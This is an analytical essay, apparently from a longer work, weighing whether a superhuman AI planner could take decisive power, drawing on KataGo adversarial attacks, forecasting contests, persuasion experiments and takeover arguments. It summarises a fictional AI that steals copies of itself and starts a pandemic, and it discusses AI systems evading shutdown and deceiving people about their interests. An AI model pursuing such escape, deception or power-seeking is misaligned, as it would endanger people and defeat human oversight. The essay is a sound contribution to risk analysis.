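Machines adapt too, and KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play like AlphaZero, is an unusually clear test of how well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo, using much the same method as Timbers and colleagues. Each attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

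The first attacker beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to end the game while it was behind on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained a new attacker, which exploits a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring, and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

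This attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although its training used only about 14% as much computing as KataGo's. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions a move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong human player, learned the method by studying its games. Playing without a computer's help, the researcher beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would make a human professional almost unbeatable.

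In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won again with a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested that defence and two others. The table gives the attackers' results against each version. More search generally makes KataGo harder to beat.

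| Version attacked | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on positions from the attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more such training | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with further examples added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
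| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| A program with a different kind of network (a transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. Nearly all the other attacks used a variation on the ring. The version that went through nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had already played, at least when it searched a moderate amount. But when it searched little, a new attacker with less than 5% of its computing budget could still beat it. The transformer's results suggest that the weakness doesn't come from one network design. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots.

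These results qualify the earlier finding that little slack remains between the best engines, because a program may have almost no room to improve against normal strong play and still be highly exploitable. If a superhuman planner has similar blind spots, people might defeat it with a method that looks foolish by ordinary standards. But they would have to find that method first, and an army would rarely have a copy of its enemy's planner to test, whereas the researchers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked.

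The experiments are less encouraging for anyone defending against a planner. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, but the defence did not extend to variations that a human player would recognise at once, partly because KataGo cannot learn between games. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that update while an attacker is still experimenting, which is closer to what an army does after its first defeat. A human novice can learn to avoid the ring from a short explanation, so mixing different kinds of defender should help. Relying on one kind is risky, since several leading Go programs share the weakness. If every ministry took advice from the same model, one successful deception could work on all of them.

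### Defenders with machines of their own

A planner's opponents will have AI tools too. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that the important contest would therefore be between AI systems that pursue a plan over years to take control and people aided by "short-term" AI. Short-term AI produces work that people can judge when it is finished, such as a piece of software or a bridge design. People would use it to secure their computers, detect intrusions and estimate the effects of decisions.

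Barak and Edelman imagine two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. Both have equally good engineers, so the AI-run company would need a large advantage in long-term strategy to dominate the other. They doubt that it would have one, mainly because distant events are so hard to predict. They add that people can often check a solution they could not have found, and that developers may be able to extract useful short-term tools from a long-term system.

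The two kinds of AI are less distinct than this suggests. The models that solved the Zero Energy range planned and revised their attacks for hours without help, but anyone could check the result at the end. A sequence of such tasks might form a long-term plan.

Grace makes the related argument that tools raise the standard an independent AI system has to beat. An AI artist would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but hardly faster than a human of late 2022 who had AI art tools. Grace thinks that having an ability oneself, rather than a tool for it, matters most in quick, small tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic can compare prices all round a supermarket, where getting out a calculator each time would be a nuisance, but has little advantage when buying a house. So Grace expects people with tools to do well at large, one-off tasks, but concedes that independent AI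 systems may have a substantial advantage in strategic situations that change rapidly. A drone cycle measured in weeks leaves time to consult an adviser, but a cyberattack that takes hours may not.

Good tools help defenders only if they notice the attack, trust the advice and act on it in time. Noticing can be the hardest part. Early in the Second World War, German magnetic mines sank ships without touching them. Once the British understood the mechanism, the countermeasure was simple. They dragged electrical cables over a ship's hull for half an hour to remove its magnetism, and repeated this every six months. But they learned how the mine worked only because the Germans had dropped one in the wrong place, and according to Weapons and Warfare's *The Magnetic Mine*, they might otherwise have spent a long time guessing. Borja (2025), in *Beyond Decision Superiority*, describes a similar case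 in which the Americans repaired a crashed Japanese Zero fighter and flew it to learn how their pilots should fight Zeros. A planner that understood this would try to leave nothing for its opponents to examine.

An AI adviser is hard to trust because it may be wrong. A general who relied on KataGo's judgement would have been told that victory was 99% certain until one move before disaster. Even good advice can be hard to accept. Barak and Edelman doubt that a company's directors would blindly follow an AI chief executive whose strategy had no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice that makes sense only after working through a huge number of variations. A government would have the same difficulty if its best defence had no short explanation. In chess, teams of people and engines once beat engines alone, but Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been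 held since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. People would have to follow an adviser that good without fully understanding its reasons to get the full benefit.

Putting a solution into use also takes time, as when users are slow to install a software patch. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian charity that supplies technology to the army, told The Strategist that in early 2023 her organisation invented a mobile workshop for repairing drones. Certification took nine months, although the organisation had written the criteria itself. A better adviser would have shortened that wait only if officials had let it change the procedure.

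In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano stated the case for well-equipped defenders in a general form, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that whatever strategy an AI system with hostile aims uses to gain influence over the long-term future, people with similar resources can use a corresponding strategy to gain about as much. If people and the AI systems working for them start with 99% of the world's resources, they should therefore keep roughly 99% of the influence. The name comes from a proof that the second player in games such as Hex cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could adopt it. Christiano discussed ways the assumption could fail, including people being unable to build AI systems that reliably work for them. Copying can also take too long. If one side copies the other's method after d months, the first side still gains about A × d.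 With an advantage of 0.3 a month and a delay of three months, that is 0.9, about the total gain from a method with the same starting advantage and a half-life of two months. The defenders can withstand this if the conflict continues on roughly equal terms, but not if they have lost their air force or their government in those three months.

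## How chance and unpredictability limit long plans

A plan can fail even if no opponent learns to counter it. Markets crash, leaders die and storms scatter fleets, and the longer a plan runs, the more of these events can disrupt it. Barak and Edelman give this as their main reason for doubting that an AI chief executive would do much better than a human one with good AI advisers. They claim that extra skill at processing information helps less the further ahead one plans.

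### Returns to skill at longer horizons

A detailed simulation of the atmosphere predicts the next few days of weather far better than any rule of thumb, but its errors grow until it does no better than the historical average for the season. Barak and Edelman expect economies and societies to behave in much the same way, because so many people act in them and each person is hard to predict. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that a simple rule can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work on those in between.

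They also offer some evidence about people. The Swedish army tested the cognitive ability of young men at conscription, and the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues matched the scores to the men's later occupations:

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
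| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman classify law and medicine as work with a medium time horizon, and running a company or a country as work with a long one. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores on cognitive tests, about 3 standard deviations above the mean. The average head of a large Swedish firm scored lower than the average doctor but earned three times as much.

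Two problems weaken the comparison. The army's scale ran from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2, so no occupation could average more than about 2 standard deviations above the mean, however able its members were. The averages also show who gets each job, not how much ability helps in it. Medical schools select students largely by their marks, while boards choosing a chief executive also look for experience and contacts. Among the chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, so ability may matter in that job too.

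Barak and Edelman consider whether companies would do better with cleverer chief executives, and find it implausible that firms would pay chief executives so much and still choose the wrong ones. But American football teams also paid well for coaches, who for decades kicked too often on fourth down. A board has even less evidence to learn from than a football team, because a chief executive makes few big decisions and success at one company may not carry over to the next. Barak and Edelman themselves give the example of Steve Jobs, who did far better at Apple than at NeXT.

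The larger problem is that the data cover only human levels of ability. Before computers, a survey would probably have found that a bank's clerks were better at mental arithmetic than its directors. That finding would have been a poor guide to what a machine doing a million sums a second could do for the bank.

Barak and Edelman see a further obstacle in training. A system that learns only from the final result of a plan needs some attempts to succeed. As with long cyberattacks, success becomes rarer with every added step. If each step worked 90% of the time, a 100-step plan would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. AlphaZero could fail that often because it could restart the game, but a country can't be restarted after a failed plan. AI models have since learned to carry out long tasks on computers, including the 15-hour attacks in the Zero Energy tests. But testers can reset the networks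 used in those tests, and a campaign for power might take years rather than hours.

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that a planner needs only one long plan that works, so showing that most such plans would fail isn't enough. The objection is logically sound, but the planner must also know which plan will work before starting, and that requires the long-range prediction that Barak and Edelman think impossible.

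### Chaos, and steering instead of predicting

Some limits on prediction apply to any intelligence at all. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base this argument on chaos theory, which deals with systems where small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the first measurement has an error ε, errors grow at a rate λ, and a forecast is useless once its error exceeds Δ, then the forecast stays useful for a time

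> T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε)

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds only a fixed amount of time to the forecast. If each bounce in a pinball machine multiplies the error in the ball's position by five, an observer whose camera locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces before the error reaches the width of the ball. A camera a million times more precise could locate the ball to the width of an atom, but would extend the prediction only to about twelve bounces. Quantum mechanics then rules out much further improvement, however clever the observer.

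Heninger and Johnson don't conclude that intelligence is useless in chaotic systems. Averages are often predictable even when individual events aren't, as in climate science, and a superhuman mind might find patterns that people have missed. But in some systems, even the averages change unpredictably.

Readers of their essay replied that a good pinball player doesn't need to predict the ball. An expert keeps it where the flippers can reach it. People likewise cope with the weather by building roofs as well as by forecasting rain. A planner could similarly choose positions that are good in most futures and revise the plan as events unfold.

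Revising a plan along the way can greatly reduce how far chance pushes it off course. Suppose chance moves a campaign one unit off course in a typical month, in a random direction. After 36 months without correction, it is typically six units off, because the total of random errors grows with the square root of time. If the planner corrects course every month, the campaign is typically only about one unit off. Cortés, for example, revised his strategy around allies he found only after landing.

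This considerably weakens Barak and Edelman's argument. They are probably right that elaborate plans of moves and countermoves are of little use over ten years, but a planner can pursue a distant goal without one. It may be enough to make slightly better choices each week than anyone else, basing each one on a forecast short enough to be reliable.

Steering requires fresh information and the freedom to change course, and some moves can't be reversed. Once German columns filled the roads through the Ardennes in 1940, their commanders could not have switched to the original plan. Opponents can steer too, and one of Heninger and Johnson's readers pointed out that a controller with quick feedback can cancel the effects of a far more intelligent rival, unless the rival disables it. A thermostat can offset the effect of an open window no matter why somebody opened it. Similarly, a government that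 watches its own power stations and counts its own troops every day could frustrate a plan that nobody in it had understood.

### Whether strategy works at all

Scholars of war have long argued about whether chance leaves any room for strategy. Betts (2000), in *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, defines strategy as a plan for using military means to achieve political ends, and answers ten arguments that no such plan can work. One is that nobody can tell beforehand which risks are reasonable. Churchill's refusal to negotiate with Hitler in 1940 now looks wise, but the odds at the time were poor, and people who know how the war ended find it hard to judge the decision fairly. Another is that wars are too complicated for results to follow from plans, so success is mostly luck that historians later attribute to a plan.

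Betts rejects the conclusion that strategy is an illusion but concedes a lot to the sceptics. He rates the prospects of carrying out any particular strategy successfully as "weak at best", but describes situations in which strategy can work. He favours simple plans, since each extra link between the fighting and the political goal is another point at which the plan can fail.

Whether a high failure rate means there is little strategic slack depends on why strategies fail. A better planner could make many more of them succeed if they fail because leaders misjudge the enemy, but not if they fail because of luck. Several of the arguments Betts discusses concern psychology, bureaucracy and political compromise. A superhuman planner might avoid the errors of judgement, but it would still need the bureaucracy to carry out its decisions.

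### How noise hides skill in poker

Luck is easier to separate from skill in poker than in war. Sotala (2016) notes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein class both as very uncertain activities in which the best moves still reliably improve the chances of success.

Two programs by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University show how large the gains from better play can be. In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em against four leading professionals and won an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm report that its successor, Pluribus, won 0.048 big blinds a hand over 10,000 hands of the six-player game, against five professionals at a time.

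Those are large margins by the standards of professional poker, but tiny compared with the luck in a single hand. Let μ be a player's average gain per hand and σ the standard deviation of the result. After N hands, the average has a standard error of σ/√N, so the gain reaches two standard errors, the usual minimum for ruling out luck, when

> N = (2σ/μ)²

With an edge of 0.05 big blinds per hand and a standard deviation of 10 big blinds, N is 400², or 160,000 hands. The table shows how slowly such an edge becomes apparent.

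| Hands played | Average winnings, big blinds | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that the better player is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 69% |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 84% |
| 160,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 98% |

Brown and Sandholm needed 10,000 hands to test Pluribus, rather than 160,000, because they removed much of the luck from the scores. Their method estimates how much a player could expect to win after each deal and subtracts the part of the result that came from good or bad cards. This lowered the standard deviation to about 2.5 big blinds a hand. Even so, the result was slightly less than two standard errors above zero.

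Nobody can correct a general's record this way, because nobody knows the odds of the events that helped or hurt the general. Generals also fight few wars. Suppose one general would win 60% of evenly matched wars and another would win 50%. The standard deviation of a single result is about 0.5, so by the same formula it would take 100 wars to tell the better general from the average one.

Chance limits what a planner can gain from any one war, and it also makes a good planner hard to recognize. An army that acquired a moderately superhuman planner couldn't tell from its results that it had one, and might stop listening after an unlucky defeat. But human armies have had the same trouble judging generals and doctrines throughout history. If luck obscures which are best, competition can't select them efficiently, and large mistakes may survive for a long time. This is a reason to expect that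 a superhuman planner could improve on human strategy.

Luck also matters less as the skill gap grows. If one side's average advantage is as large as the standard deviation of a single result, that side wins a single contest about 84% of the time. A war contains thousands of separate decisions, so some of the luck averages out before the end. The poker arithmetic applies most directly to a conflict decided by one gamble, like the German crossing of the Meuse.

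### Forecasting as a live test

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple software. They argue that machines easily beat people at chess mainly because they calculate faster, and that few important tasks depend on speed in this way. In many other tasks, they think, people already come close to the irreducible error, the part of prediction error that no skill can remove.

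A standard formula shows what they mean. Suppose an event has probability p, given everything that anyone could know, and a forecaster gives it probability f. If the event scores 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the average squared error of the forecast is

> p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

A forecast's expected squared error is the sum of an irreducible part, which comes from chance, and the forecaster's own error, which skill can reduce. If the true chance is 70% and the forecaster says 60%, the irreducible part is 0.21 and the forecaster's error adds only 0.01, so the forecaster scores almost as well as a perfect one. But someone who can pay 60 cents for a contract with a 70% chance of paying a dollar makes an average profit of about 17%. A small gap in accuracy can therefore be worth a lot to someone who acts on it.

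The forecasting website Metaculus has run the most direct test. In its FutureEval tournaments, ten professional forecasters with excellent records compete with AI bots on the same questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring tournament, which scored both sides on the same 99 questions, on topics such as company results, petrol prices and politics. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's comments. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined the ten best bots into a team, choosing them by their results on other questions so that luck on the shared ones didn't affect the choice.

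For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the professionals' probability. A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score for each season. The last column converts this average into the probability the bots would give to an outcome if the professionals gave it 50%.

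| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The professionals' lead fell from 20 points a question to about a quarter of a point in roughly a year. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. But working back from the p-value gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either team could still be moderately better.

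Individual professionals did better than individual bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of the ten best.

ForecastBench, a separate test, supports the same conclusion. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people Tetlock's research identified as exceptionally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems' results were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters'. The one-sided p-value for the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information on each, and combines forecasts from several models.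 It also became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that finding. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong:

- The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so the comparison depends on extrapolating from an old result. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this, and planned a new round for autumn 2026.
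- They worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier experiments had shown that teams do better.
- Many questions resemble "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?", which a forecaster can mostly answer from a database.
- The systems may copy market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. In September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI system's had fallen below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but one correct forecast of a likely event is weak evidence. Good Judgment says its forecasters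 have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

The Metaculus tournaments avoid most of these problems because the human forecasts are current, made by a team and kept hidden. When Good Judgment published its objections, it could still cite the large lead held by Metaculus's professionals, but it no longer can after the spring and summer results. Copying remains a concern on ForecastBench, where 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were shown and none demonstrably beat it.

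### Why a tie does not settle the question

The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), calls Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction a great test case and admits that he has found no decisive argument against it. If AI reaches the level of the best humans and then stops improving, they are probably right that people were already near the limit. If it keeps improving, they are wrong, and he would expect machines to pass the human level in other skills too. AI reaches the human level in both cases, so both views predict a tie when it first gets there.

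The latest results don't yet show which path AI is on. Scores barely changed between spring and summer 2026, which could be the start of a plateau. But the change was easily small enough to be chance (p = 0.784), and with a 6-point margin of error, a real improvement of several points could have gone undetected. Alexander expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

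Some evidence suggests that AI forecasters can surpass the best humans. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans, but changed his mind a year later. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI forecasters still can't read some web pages and sometimes misapply probability or are too confident. A system that ties with the best people despite making avoidable mistakes probably has room to improve.

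Earlier claims about the limit were also too pessimistic. Tetlock's first large study found that experts were no better than attentive newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was impossible. They asked how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and whether anyone could have foreseen it. Tetlock then ran a tournament with shorter-range, more precise questions. According to Sotala, its superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were at 100 days. Kahneman and Klein may still be right about forecasts decades ahead, but over a year it was possible to do much better than ordinary forecasters did.

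Copying market prices could also make forecasting seem closer to its limit than it is. A system that mostly repeats those prices can't do much better than the crowd that sets them, so its scores would level off near the crowd's even if a better forecaster were possible. Before counting a plateau on ForecastBench as evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, researchers would need to check whether copying had caused it.

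These tests also don't cover the horizons that Barak and Edelman have in mind. The Metaculus questions resolve within a few months, so a machine could outperform people on all of them and still be no better at predicting the state of an alliance in ten years.

### What a machine gains from a tie

A machine can do far more forecasting than a person, even without better judgement. De Neufville thinks this is its main advantage, since a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read the Ethiopian election board's results in Amharic.

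A founder told Alexander that his AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Alexander asked whether it could repeat that growth over the next seven months, which would have produced more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because his system had already taken the limited amount of easy money on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

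The story fits the distinction between slack against present opponents and slack against the best reply. The system profited from other traders' mistakes, making a few thousand dollars at a time before prices corrected. The easy gains ran out as it traded, but the founder kept the $2 million. The system didn't have to forecast better than the best humans, who could find the same mispriced bets but could not check hundreds of markets a week. Alexander heard the story at a conference, where founders whose systems lost money had less reason to talk, so it is weak evidence of how often this works.

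A military or political planner could use the same capacity to compare plans. One of the AI forecasts Alexander commissioned took five minutes and cost $8, so a thousand would cost $8,000. Suppose the plans' true chances of success average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each forecast is typically off by 10 points. The table shows the average true chance of success for the plan with the highest forecast.

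| Plans compared | Forecasts typically wrong by 10 points | Perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56% | 58% |
| 30 | 64% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 82% |

In one of the US Air Force's experiments, the human team produced three plans. A staff that can assess that many gains only two points from perfect foresight, but 17 from assessing a thousand plans with its present accuracy. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting, a planner could find much better plans than people do by assessing more of them.

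The real gain would be smaller. Many of the thousand plans would be variations on one idea and would share its flaws. The forecast for the chosen plan would also average about 96%, against a true chance of 73%, because the plan that looks best usually does so partly because its forecast is too high. A planner that didn't allow for this would take more risk than it realized. It would also have trouble learning how accurate its forecasts were, since nobody finds out what would have happened under the 999 plans it rejected.

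### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that most persuasion tests don't require people to do this. In one, Google DeepMind measured whether people believed a claim after talking to a model, or whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical, and compare the task to talking a dog out of a bone.

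Experiments from 2025 found that models are very good at changing opinions. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Lin and colleagues had people discuss an election with a model that argued for one candidate. Before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. The most persuasive models used many factual claims, and also made more false ones.

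Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing the prediction in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). They paid people for correct quiz answers while a model or another person tried to talk them into particular answers. When trying to mislead, the model lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the human persuaders by about 8, so people lost more money by listening to the model. However, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns trained humans, and the human persuaders in this study were not professionals, although they earned a bonus for success.

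The stakes were also small, and nobody in the quiz knowingly chose to lose money. Getting a guard to open a gate they know should stay shut is presumably much harder. But a planner could often avoid that problem by deceiving people about what is in their interest, as the model did in the quiz.

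## Whether the openings that exist add up to decisive power

An AI system that could outforecast any professional, break into most networks and talk people into mistakes would be dangerous, but it would not necessarily be able to rule anyone. Getting from those abilities to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage takes an argument with five premises:

1. Openings exist: real conflicts contain better plans that people have missed.
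2. A superhuman planner finds them before people find and close them.
3. It can act on what it finds.
4. The separate gains combine into one large advantage.
5. That advantage finishes the contest before others respond.

Computer security provides good evidence that openings exist and that machines find them, but much weaker evidence that these openings add up to decisive power, since most recorded flaws have led to no attack.

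Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion 33%. At 95% each, the conclusion gets 77%, and at 50% it gets 3%, so people who differ moderately over each premise can disagree widely about the conclusion. Yudkowsky has criticised arguments that use this arithmetic to dismiss a claim. He calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people split a claim into many stages, give each one too low a probability, and forget routes that skip some of them.

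### Predicting the winner without naming the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares accept all five premises. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence, an AI system smarter than humanity collectively, will kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like present methods. Much of the book is about why such a system's goals would conflict with ours. The book relies heavily on comparisons to argue that the system would win.

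One analogy is with chess. A person playing Stockfish can be almost certain of losing without being able to say which move will beat them, because anyone who could reliably predict that would play as well as Stockfish. By the same reasoning, people's failure to imagine how a superintelligence would defeat them is no evidence that it couldn't.

In the other comparison, Yudkowsky and Soares liken the conflict to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army, as Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The regiment's officers could not have listed the weapons that would kill them, because they lacked the science behind those weapons. A superintelligence might likewise use science that nobody has yet worked out. It could also think thousands of times faster than a person and copy itself in minutes.

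An argument that relies on unspecified moves is hard to test. If a sceptic shows that one plan for taking over the world would fail, a believer can reply that a superintelligence would choose another, so no number of failed plans would count against the claim.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the outcome as easier to predict than the route. AI Frontiers' 2025 summary of their book describes losing control as the "one easy call" about where AI is heading. Such predictions can be sound. A physicist can predict that an ice cube in hot tea will melt without being able to predict where each molecule will go. The book also includes a three-chapter story in which an AI system called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually builds microscopic factories that copy themselves. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* discusses technologies that an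 advanced AI might realistically develop. The story at least gives critics a specific plan to examine, though showing that Sable's plan would fail would not refute the general claim.

The general reply is only partly convincing. The physicist relies on a tested law, and the chess player on a long record of engines beating people from equal positions. No such record exists for a superintelligence against a civilisation. Odds chess also shows that skill alone isn't enough to predict the winner when the sides start unequal. So the argument shows that being unable to imagine how we would lose is a poor reason to feel safe, but not how likely we are to lose.

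The cavalry comparison has a similar gap, because the modern army has two centuries of industry as well as better ideas. A modern officer who took command of the regiment in 1825 would know about machine guns but have only horses, sabres and carbines. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could shorten the wait for new weapons by simulating more, learning more from existing observations, designing with wide margins for error, and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus grants that these methods could save a lot of time, but doubts that they would make self-replicating factories easy, especially for a system only moderately better than people.

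Kraus also objects that the world in the Sable story is implausibly passive. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. In reality, a proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026. By then AISI was testing how well models attack networks and officials were warning about AI-driven attacks, so the real world was more alert than Sable's.

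### Contests that no player could win

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel denies that the necessary openings exist. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he compares the problem to the Kobayashi Maru, a training exercise in *Star Trek* that no cadet can win. If a superintelligence has to play chess with only a king and pawns, no brilliant move can save it, because an ordinary player can trade pieces until the superintelligence has nothing left to resist with.

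Hoel thinks a small handicap would be enough to defeat a superintelligence in more complex games. In StarCraft, a computer game about building and commanding armies, he expects great human players would consistently beat a superintelligence if they could start 30 seconds earlier. Thinking 100 times faster would not speed up its factories to match. He then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone player must defeat every nation without dying. The superintelligence starts with a single unit, while humanity starts with bases all over the map.

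Results from odds chess support Hoel on the large handicap but count against him on the small ones, since Leela could often win after starting without a rook. The effect of a handicap has to be measured in each game, and Hoel's figure of 30 seconds is a guess.

He also asks how a machine could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. A reader replied that a plan may work whatever the weather. Planners can also wait for better weather. In June 1944 the Allies postponed the Normandy landings by a day because of a bad forecast, and went ahead when the next forecast showed a break in the storms.

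The same reader noticed that Hoel claims only that nobody can "consistently" win Conquer the World. People would have reason to worry about a plan that worked even one time in ten, although the planner would have reason to hesitate, since a failed attempt might get it shut down. Hoel adds that an intelligent system would recognise a hopeless position, and the reader thinks such a system would usually do better to find a safe niche than to risk everything on conquest. That is reassuring only if the system has such a niche and expects people to leave it alone.

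### Knowledge and experiments

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that a planner could find and use enough openings by thinking alone. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), he says it is entirely possible that AI will eventually surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks, but he rejects the stronger claim that a single system will do this so quickly that it can take over the world.

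As a student, Lee helped write a chess program that listed every sequence of four moves, scored the final positions by counting pieces, and worked backwards to the best first move. More computing power would have made it stronger, but most important tasks also need knowledge that no program can work out from a set of rules. Thomas Edison's laboratory, for example, tried 1,600 materials in its search for a good light-bulb filament, and when the fighting starts, a general learns which assumptions were wrong.

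Knowledge also doesn't transfer as freely as computing power. Knowing French literature won't help a machine design rockets, and rocket companies keep much of what they know to themselves. Lee therefore expects many specialised systems, with power spread among their owners. He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning, that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people.

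Lee raised the problem of experiments with Bostrom, who had imagined a superintelligence designing tiny machines and spreading them secretly across the globe. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could choose a structure that works despite uncertainty, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. One of Lee's readers gave the real example of skyscrapers, which engineers get right the first time by calculating rather than by building trial versions.

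That works because others have tested steel and concrete for more than a century, and because a builder can add extra strength where the calculations are uncertain. A weapon based on new science has no such history of tests, and a planner that accepts only designs with wide margins will have fewer to choose from. Bostrom's reply shows how a planner could reduce the number of experiments, but it gives little reason to expect that a planner could avoid them entirely.

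Some of the arguments in Lee's article have held up better than others. He suspected that AI would level off near human performance on many tasks once it had absorbed what people know. Since then, AI systems have solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve and found weaknesses in cryptography that experts had missed. Experiments in those fields need only a computer, so the results don't weaken his point about physical trials. His point about private knowledge is weaker now, because companies give AI agents access to their files and code so that the agents can do the work.

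### When intelligence is one advantage among many

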